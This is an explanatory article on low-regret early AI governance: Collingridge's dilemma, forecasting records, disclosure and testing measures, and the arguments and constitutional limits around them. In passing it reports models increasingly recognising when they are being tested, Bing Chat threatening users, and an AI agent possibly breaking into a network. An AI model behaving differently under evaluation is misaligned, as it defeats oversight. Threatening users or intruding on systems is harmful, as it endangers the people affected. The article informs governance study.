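# Low-regret early AI governance measures under uncertainty about AI capabilities

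## The timing problem and the early measures proposed for it

Low-regret AI governance measures are steps a government can take before it knows how capable AI systems will become. They impose little burden if the feared risk never appears and help if it does. A "no-regret" measure meets a stricter test, since it does more good than harm in every case. Most low-regret proposals either require AI developers to disclose information or enable a public body to gather it directly. They do not set binding limits, which forbid, cap or place conditions on what a developer may build or release.

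Interest in low-regret measures comes from a timing problem that legislatures face. A bill on advanced AI may take two years to draft, negotiate and bring into force, and nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do by then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Legislators who pass strict rules now may address the wrong danger, but if they wait until the danger is clear, they may be too late to prevent it.

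### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British historian of science David Collingridge stated this problem in general form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's reconstruction of the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), a society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if people know that the technology has or will have those effects and are able to change it. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but do not know what to change, and by the time they know, change has become expensive and slow.

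Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how manufacturers designed cars and how people used them, but nobody could foresee air pollution, lead in petrol or dependence on a fuel that would run out. Decades later the effects were obvious, but by then cities, industries and habits had grown up around the car.

The two halves of the timing problem have different causes. Ignorance comes first because a young technology is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes the general point about regulation that a technology's effects become visible only once firms have built it into products, deployed it at scale and embedded it in social and economic life. Rigidity comes later because technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

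Collingridge thought that trying to escape the dilemma by improving prediction, as most attempts do, would fail. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he took error to be unavoidable and asked which errors a society could most easily correct. He considered a decision under ignorance good if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it did much damage. He therefore preferred systems that are easy to control, and recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing low fixed costs where the cost of correction is unknown, and watching for errors long after the original decision.

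Collingridge also listed the features of technologies that are hard to correct. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarises them as long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, share several of them. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation, and companies have announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions. By Collingridge's criteria, AI could become hard to redirect while its effects are still poorly understood.

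Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions correctable has drawn more criticism than his diagnosis. Croy objects that staying correctable costs money, both for monitoring and for keeping alternatives open. Deciding how much to spend requires some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the prediction Collingridge ruled out. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have priced a programme to monitor car exhaust. Croy concludes that people can predict a little in most real cases, and that a sensible portfolio should include some correctable options without consisting only of them. He adds that when a problem is pressing, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable.

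Genus and Stirling raise political objections to Collingridge's remedy. He wanted change in small steps, which they see as in tension with problems, such as climate change, that seem to demand fast and broad transformation. They accept that small steps can add up to a large change but think the tension remains. They also fault Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence a decision against powerful interests.

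He also warned about fields dominated by a few experts. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. AI governance has a similar problem because the companies that build the most capable models also hold most of the evidence about them.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for governments, under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but it makes no policy recommendations. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report's central idea is the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but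 waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to risks.

The 2026 edition traces the dilemma to two sources. The first is that scientists do not understand the systems well enough. They cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. The second source is that developers know things outsiders do not, such as what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how a model performed on internal tests. Better science would not close this second gap, but a disclosure law can narrow it, which explains why so many early proposals concern disclosure.

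The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, and writers sometimes treat the two as one, but they differ in two ways. Collingridge described a technology that settles into a mature form, such as the car, which people come to understand only after society has grown around it. AI models keep changing, so a careful study of one generation may appear after developers have replaced it, and waiting does not guarantee that researchers will catch up. The risk of acting early is also different. Collingridge's early regulator does not yet understand the technology but can still change it easily, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry that the early rule itself will prove hard to change.

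Because of this difference, proposals for early AI governance mostly aim to make rules correctable, whereas Collingridge wanted correctable technologies. A law with an expiry date does not make AI systems themselves easier to withdraw, and some are already impossible to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, after releasing them. Developers can therefore remove some of a government's options even when the government remains free to change its rules.

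### What the forecasting record shows

If experts could forecast AI capabilities well, legislators could write rules for the systems they expected, and much of the timing problem would disappear. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

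Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

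Even the evidence that governments commissioned aged quickly. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research from before December 2025, reported that experts gave models a 50% chance of reaching 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. The same authors also projected that, if the trend held, AI systems would complete software projects lasting several hours with an 80% success rate in 2027 or 2028. According to Todd, models passed three hours at that success rate in April 2026, two months after the report came out.

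Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an unusually fast path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, however.

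Short-range forecasts of AI progress have been mostly accurate. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for governments because offensive cyber capability is among the risks that early measures are meant to catch.

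Forecasts of AI capabilities have therefore tended to be too low, but a legislature needs more than capability scores. Forecasters mostly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds they were right. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while hospitals and small firms adopt AI slowly. If legislators misjudge the pace of adoption, their rules may be premature or too weak.

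The recent record also leaves it unclear how fast AI will progress over the next few years. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues, or accelerates enough for AI systems to match or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD judged all four plausible. The events of 2026 weigh against the slow end of that range but provide less evidence about the fast end. In one pilot study, AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that the field would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, while superforecasters gave 8%.

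### The measures

The early measures differ mainly in who receives the information and who produces it.

A transparency duty is a legal duty to make information public. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Researchers, journalists and competitors can then compare the framework with what the developer does.

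Under a reporting duty, companies send information to a government body, often in confidence, so the duty can cover material that they could not safely publish. US President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order directed developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. This is an example of a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a law applies. Thresholds are simple to administer but become outdated. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it runs, which is not included in a count of training operations, and that by 2030 a given level of capability might need 10 to 100 times less compute.

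A model registry is an official list in which developers must enter models that meet set criteria. At a minimum, it lets a regulator see which models exist and who is responsible for them. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models above a compute threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of them.

Incident tracking means recording and sharing cases in which the development or use of AI has caused harm, so that people can spot patterns across events that look isolated. It covers what has already gone wrong, whereas companies use safety frameworks to set out what they plan to do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes serious-incident reporting for the most advanced models.

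In government testing, a public body tests a model itself, so it does not have to rely on the developer's results. The UK's AI Security Institute does this, sometimes before a model is released. Testing requires skilled staff and access to the model, which makes it one of the more expensive measures on the list.

Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing staff who tell the authorities about a risk. It covers information that companies aren't required to report, and SB 53 contains a version of it.

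A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. It can be added to any of the other measures. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, so Congress had to debate them again.

### Reversible and informative are separate properties

Advocates of early action often describe these measures as both reversible and informative. Each claim needs its own test.

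A measure is reversible if a government can end it quickly and if ending it restores the earlier position with little loss. Repealing a measure does not always undo its effects. A legislature can abolish a transparency duty in one vote, but it cannot withdraw a document that has already revealed a security weakness. Similarly, a government can easily close a testing institute, but rebuilding the expertise of its staff would take years.

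A measure is informative if its results would differ depending on whether AI systems are dangerous, and if those results reach someone able to act on them. A transparency duty is uninformative when every company can satisfy it with the same general assurances. A one-year ban on training larger models would be fairly reversible, but a government would learn little from it about the models that nobody had built. A sunset clause gives legislators a reason to review the evidence from other measures by a set date, but produces no information itself.

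Collingridge included both properties in his definition of a correctable decision, one whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo. But he meant information about whether the decision itself was wrong. A government might learn a good deal about frontier models from a registry and nothing about whether the registry is worth its cost. Early measures need both kinds of evidence if they are to preserve option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and help a government decide when to make that choice.

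Governments that accept all of this can still take three positions. The first is to adopt cheap, reversible measures now to gather information, and to postpone binding limits until more is known. The second is to rely on existing law and wait for clear harms before writing rules specific to AI. The third is to impose binding limits now, since, on this view, conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on.

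## The case for early, reversible steps

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest statement of the strategy. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to build their ability to regulate well later. They also think that some measures improve safety while barely hindering innovation, even though many people treat AI policy as a trade-off between the two, and that governments should adopt all such measures.

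### The assumptions behind radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will come of them, or how best to govern them.
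3. Governments will inevitably oversee a technology this powerful if it has military uses.
4. The capacity for oversight takes years to build, because governments must recruit scarce experts, set up secure channels for information and draft flexible legal powers.

Winter and Bullock use the assumption about military uses to answer people who would leave AI to the market. A person can believe that governments overregulated nuclear power and still accept that private citizens should not be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as important in war as nuclear weapons, governments will intervene, and an unprepared government will probably do it badly. Winter and Bullock's reply to people who want strict rules now is that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set rules for home taping, and the personal computer made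 the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

People who doubt that transformative AI is near can still support most of the measures. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, is a joint statement by two teams with opposed forecasts. One team wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and the other expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have staff with the technical skill to follow the industry. The case for these measures therefore does not depend on how fast AI advances, although the case for spending enormous sums on them does.

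### The measures and their costs

Winter and Bullock begin with powers to gather information, and would combine transparency requirements with reporting to a federal office. To show how light these requirements could be, they cite a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. By their account, it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. Reporting takes more work than sending an email, since somebody has to run the tests and write up the results, but the leading developers already do much of this.

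The other measures are as follows:

- **Whistleblower protection.** California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock want federal law to protect reports of serious danger even when the company has broken no law.
- **Information sharing.** Governments would assure companies that exchanging safety information does not breach antitrust law, and would set up secure channels between agencies and with allies.
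- **Updatable definitions.** California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. A regulator could have changed the definition faster than a legislature.
- **Evaluations.** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, a basis in statute, a wider mandate and more money.
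- **Security of model weights.** The federal government would write voluntary security standards and could make them a condition of its grants and contracts. A government has little control over a model that a foreign power has stolen.
- **Hiring.** Winter and Bullock consider this the most important factor. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

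Winter and Bullock claim that the whole programme would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is easy to accept for hiring and for sharing information within government. The burden of the duties on companies depends on how they are drafted, as Winter and Bullock partly concede. Onerous reporting rules could harm innovation, and overly broad whistleblower protection could make it easier for employees to take trade secrets.

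CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes similar light-touch measures, many of which need no new law, but puts more weight on what the US government can give companies. Security agencies could share threat intelligence and their experience of protecting secret facilities, and government laboratories could use classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks. CSET also wants developers to publish the specification for how their models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Finally, it proposes that CAISI develop best practices with industry. That work would also inform later legislation, for example by showing whether developers could meet a required level of resistance to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's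 safeguards.

### How much spending the argument justifies

The word "radical" refers to the scale of the effort. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these measures. They write that even if the money had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on so large a transition would justify the cost a thousand times over.

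By an expected-value calculation, a measure that costs C and has a probability p of producing a benefit B is worth funding when p × B is greater than C. If p is 5%, the benefit has to be more than 20 times the cost, so a $1 billion programme would need to produce over $20 billion in the cases where it worked. $20 billion is less than 0.1% of annual US economic output. For budgets of this size the argument is convincing, and a government does not need to be confident that a measure will work before paying for it.

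This argument does not justify almost unlimited spending. For the $1 billion programme to be worth a thousand times its cost, the benefit would have to be $20 trillion, and Winter and Bullock do not estimate the benefit of any measure. "Some positive impact" on a huge transition could still be small. As the budget grows, the required benefit rises and the best uses of the money run out.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, at least 1% a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year, which would cover all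 efforts to reduce AI risk.

The 95% and 5% figures also leave out the chance that a measure does harm. If a programme had a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal damage, its expected benefit would be zero however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but this has to be shown for each measure. Some resources are also harder to expand than money. Legislators who use their influence to pass one bill have less for the next, so they still have to rank the measures.

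The argument might also seem to justify strict licensing, since a supporter could say that a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth almost any cost to the industry. Winter and Bullock would answer that lost innovation differs from lost money, because the benefits of AI may be as large as its risks. Powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and restrictions in democracies could leave the research to authoritarian states. They make these points against the claim that extinction is an infinite harm that outweighs any finite benefit.

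That answer works as an objection to rules that would greatly slow AI development. It is weaker against a limit that would slow it only slightly, such as a two-week delay before each release, which the same expected-value reasoning might support. Winter and Bullock's distinction between building capacity and restricting developers therefore depends on how much each rule would slow development, which they do not measure.

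Loss of liberty raises a similar problem. A government that misused its power over transformative AI could do damage on the same scale as the transition, so a 5% chance of helping cannot justify giving it that power. Winter and Bullock accept this, which is why they leave wider emergency powers off their list.

An almost unlimited budget is also hard to call low-regret, because taxpayers would lose a great deal if transformative AI never arrived. Most of the measures could run on ordinary budgets.

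### Missing evidence as a reason to act

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recommend similar measures, but they start by responding to politicians and researchers who want AI rules to wait for stronger evidence. Newsom, for instance, said when he vetoed SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence before requiring disclosure makes that evidence harder to obtain.

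Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce the missing information.

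Developers have reasons to withhold this information. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to avoid describing dangers in writing, because an opponent in court may obtain the documents. If the law required every developer to document risks and precautions, and let courts compare these documents across developers, a careless company would stand out. Such a duty could improve companies' conduct as well as reveal it. It could also cost companies much more than the paperwork, because they might lose lawsuits on the evidence of their own documents. That makes the claim of "negligible burdens" harder to defend.

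Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy. They include a national AI institute, model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and labels on AI-generated content. Most of the others require developers to document things such as their risk assessments, security, computing resources or shutdown procedures. The table shows how many of the goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025, according to Casper and colleagues' ratings.

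| Jurisdiction | Met in full | Met in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States (federal) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' documents. Since then, California and New York have passed transparency laws for frontier developers. The ratings cover what laws and institutions provide for on paper, so a high count does not mean a government has learned much.

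Casper and colleagues also warn that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) examines both histories in more detail. It presents the conclusions of a working group that Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month of his veto, and takes no position on any bill.

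Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied against strong warnings, and the first US rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The working group concluded that governments need a "trust but verify" approach, with early disclosure and independent checks on what companies disclose.

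Commenters on the group's draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and cooperate more than tobacco or oil companies did. The group wrote that it did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. Another weakness is that tobacco and climate change are famous because the warnings proved right, so they do not show how often early action turns out to be unnecessary. They are still evidence that a company with a commercial interest may misreport what it knows, which is enough to support independent checks.

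The working group also argues, on more practical grounds, that companies could disclose much more before giving up anything valuable, because norms in the AI industry are immature. They could, for instance, publish facts that their competitors already know. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

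Incident reporting could cost governments more. The group cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though it expects the benefits to be far larger. It also notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It therefore recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and widening the definition as reports come in.

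### Where supporters disagree

Supporters differ most on audits. Winter and Bullock would add them only after reporting and transparency rules were working, and call them "not quite as light-touch". Casper and colleagues list independent assessment among the goals governments can pursue immediately. The joint statement in Asterisk calls for auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training as well as at the end.

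CSET asks for a legal safe harbour, which would protect outside researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions when they test a model. Bommasani and colleagues call third-party assessment essential and also recommend a safe harbour, because companies' terms of service often prohibit such research. Commenters on their draft pointed out that auditors still lack agreed standards and access to models. A safe harbour is cheaper and easier to reverse than an audit requirement, but it does not oblige a developer to open its internal systems. An audit provides information if the developer only has to publish the result, but it works as a licence if the developer has to pass before release.

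Supporters also disagree about compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues defend them for registration and similar duties, where a badly placed threshold causes only some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute at most as a first filter, because it is a poor guide to risk.

They also interpret the history of the internet differently. Winter and Bullock think the US government's hands-off approach has held up fairly well. Bommasani and colleagues describe a missed chance to secure the network while it was still a government project. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. In Bommasani and colleagues' view, some early design choices cannot wait until the government is better informed.

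### The objection that capacity invites overuse

Critics can object that a government with more staff, information and legal authority will look for reasons to use them, and will see problems that don't exist. Winter and Bullock accept that this concern is legitimate. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) writes that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

Winter and Bullock reply that the measures on their list are mild. An agency that receives reports, tests models and employs experts cannot use those powers to ban anything. They also expect an unprepared government to regulate more harshly and clumsily once the public becomes alarmed, so companies may benefit from a more competent government. Casper and colleagues add that if disclosure rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based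 policy should work.

Winter and Bullock also rely on oversight by elected officials, meaning Congress and the White House in the United States. Their own essay gives reasons to doubt this safeguard. They write that the US government appears to be punishing Anthropic over a contract dispute by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. White House oversight offers little protection when the abuse comes from the executive branch. They also note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, so Congress might be slow to correct a mistake.

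## The case for waiting until harms are clear

Some people want governments to write no AI-specific rules, even light ones, until someone shows a serious harm that existing law does not cover. The best-known form of this view is "permissionless innovation", which holds that people should be allowed to develop and sell a new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict it must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Adam Thierer popularised the idea in a 2014 book of that name. He works at the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets and limited government.

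Thierer does not oppose all legislation. In his 2025 testimony to Congress, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he warned that American developers were being squeezed between "overzealous European regulation" and "excessive state and local mandates". Later that year, in *AI at a Crossroads*, he urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. He is partly concerned that a duty that costs little in one state may cost a lot when dozens of states each write their own version. A single national reporting duty would avoid most of that cost.

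Conservatives disagree about whether to wait. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, writes in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* that doing nothing is "a very risky gamble", and favours targeted rules on transparency and accountability.

### Existing law already applies

General law already applies to AI companies. A company that lies about its product may commit fraud, the maker of a defective product may have to compensate the people it injures, and anyone who fails to take reasonable care can face a negligence claim. If a hospital's AI tool recommends a fatal dose, a court can ask whether the developer and the hospital took reasonable care, as it would with a faulty infusion pump, and it doesn't need a legal definition of AI to do so. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful in advance, without a regulator telling them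 how.

Relying on the courts after harm occurs works best when the harm is limited in size and easy to trace. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Claimants also have to prove what went wrong, and the developer usually holds the evidence. Criminal offences such as computer intrusion generally require intent, so if an AI agent breaks into a company's network when nobody meant it to, prosecutors may have no one to charge.

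Disclosure duties can make existing law more effective. A court could not find a company's safety statements false if it had published none, but customers and prosecutors can compare a published safety framework with the company's conduct. The argument that existing law is enough is therefore stronger against a new licensing regime than against a duty to disclose.

### Regulators cannot specify a risk they do not understand

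For almost two years, companies had to prepare for duties under Colorado's AI law that might change before they applied. The state legislature passed the law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions such as bank lending and school enrolment. In April 2026, before it had taken effect, lawmakers were preparing to rewrite it, the Miami Herald reported. Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued, alleging that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague and that the law compelled speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

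Waiting for a clear harm does not guarantee better drafting. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The first draft was far too broad and would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

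A badly placed threshold in a licensing law could keep a harmless product off the market, while the same mistake in a model registry causes only extra paperwork. Supporters of waiting are right that legislators will get definitions wrong, and this is a good reason to attach early definitions only to duties that are easy to comply with.

### Nobody reports the harm from delay

Harms from using AI are easier to see than harms from delaying it. A patient injured because an AI tool misread a scan may sue, but patients whom a better tool would have helped never find out that a rule kept it off the market for a year. Economists have made this argument about drug approval for decades. Incident tracking has the same problem because it records harms from using AI but none from doing without it. A government that learned about AI mainly from incident reports would therefore underestimate the harm of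 delaying it.

The size of the loss depends on how long a rule delays a product. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a year. A licensing process that delayed its release by a year would mean 1,000 lives lost. A report that delayed it by two days would mean about five, and a report that didn't delay it would mean none. To use this argument against disclosure duties, opponents need evidence that the duties slow releases. They might find some, for example if developers held products back for fear of what their own documents would reveal in court.

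Regulation is also only one cause of delay. Kapoor and Narayanan list it alongside the time companies need to build products and reorganise work around them, and removing a light reporting duty would not shorten either.

### Temporary and narrow powers tend to grow

President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Congress passed that law in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industrial production. A power that legislators create for one emergency can therefore serve a different purpose decades later.

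Kapoor and Narayanan explain why restrictions on AI in particular might expand. Suppose a government restricts the release of a model to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals. The restriction works only while nobody else offers that capability, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. To preserve the restriction, the government would have to limit open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then access to capable models through companies' online services. It would end up licensing each release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who propose extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

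A reporting duty does not create the same pressure, because it does not depend on keeping a capability scarce. It still works if a competitor releases a similar model, although the government may want reports from the competitor too.

Governments have also given up powers over technology. During the 1990s the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for reading private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case supports Thierer's side because the restrictions put a valuable technology at risk, but it also shows that such powers do not always last.

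### Forced disclosure as compelled speech

The constitutional objection applies directly to light measures. In the United States, the First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, so a court has to decide how strictly to review it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

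- **Strict scrutiny** applies by default when a law dictates what somebody must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, which in its core sense means speech that proposes a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a Supreme Court case of 1985, applies to required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most disclosure laws survive it.

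The leading case on online platforms is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on California's AB 587. The law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how much content they had flagged in each. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp. sued, and a lower court refused to block the law.

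The appeals court reversed that decision. California had called the law a transparency measure, and the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They wrote that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were not. They also rejected the idea that any information useful to customers counts as commercial, since a state could then force a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations. The judges applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less intrusive options, such as requiring platforms to disclose whether they moderated a category without having to define it. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), a post from a conservative think tank, called the ruling an important First Amendment victory.

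Courts have since reviewed several other Californian disclosure laws. All the rulings in the table are preliminary, so the final decisions could differ.

| Required disclosure | Court | Standard applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How platforms define and moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Strict | Blocked |
| Risks that online services pose to children | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Strict | Blocked |
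| Summaries of AI training data | District court, March 2026 | Intermediate | In force, under appeal |
| A company's own greenhouse gas emissions and those from energy it buys | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Intermediate | In force |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Strict | Blocked |
| Climate-related financial risks | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Strict | Blocked |

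The climate ruling offers the closest parallel to safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court separated factual reports of past emissions from climate-risk reports, which require predictions and judgments about how a company should respond. A developer's account of its tests and their results resembles the emissions reports, while its assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk reports. Judges who followed this distinction might uphold part of a law such as SB 53 and block the rest.

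States defending safety-framework laws would have good replies. A framework concerns the developer's own product, not third parties' conduct. Leading developers were also publishing frameworks before any law required it, which makes the documents look more like the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* treated as possible commercial speech. Catastrophic AI risk is also arguably less politically charged than hate speech, though that may change.

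Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Following this advice would make a law easier to defend in court but could make the disclosures less informative, because a government often most wants to know how dangerous a developer thinks its model is. Having companies report to an official instead of the public may not remove the legal risk, since the companies in *X Corp.* had to submit their reports to the attorney general.

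A defeat in court could also limit what governments can do later, because a legislature cannot repeal an unfavourable constitutional ruling as it could a transparency duty. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend. One unlawful clause can also endanger the lawful ones. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the whole emissions law could be struck down if a lower court finds that the clause on suppliers and customers cannot be separated from the rest.

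The climate judges also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring risk reports. If courts reasoned the same way about AI, some binding limits could be easier to defend than a duty to disclose. That would be awkward for people who oppose disclosure because they want less regulation. But a ban on publishing a model might also raise a free-speech claim, as the controls on encryption software did.

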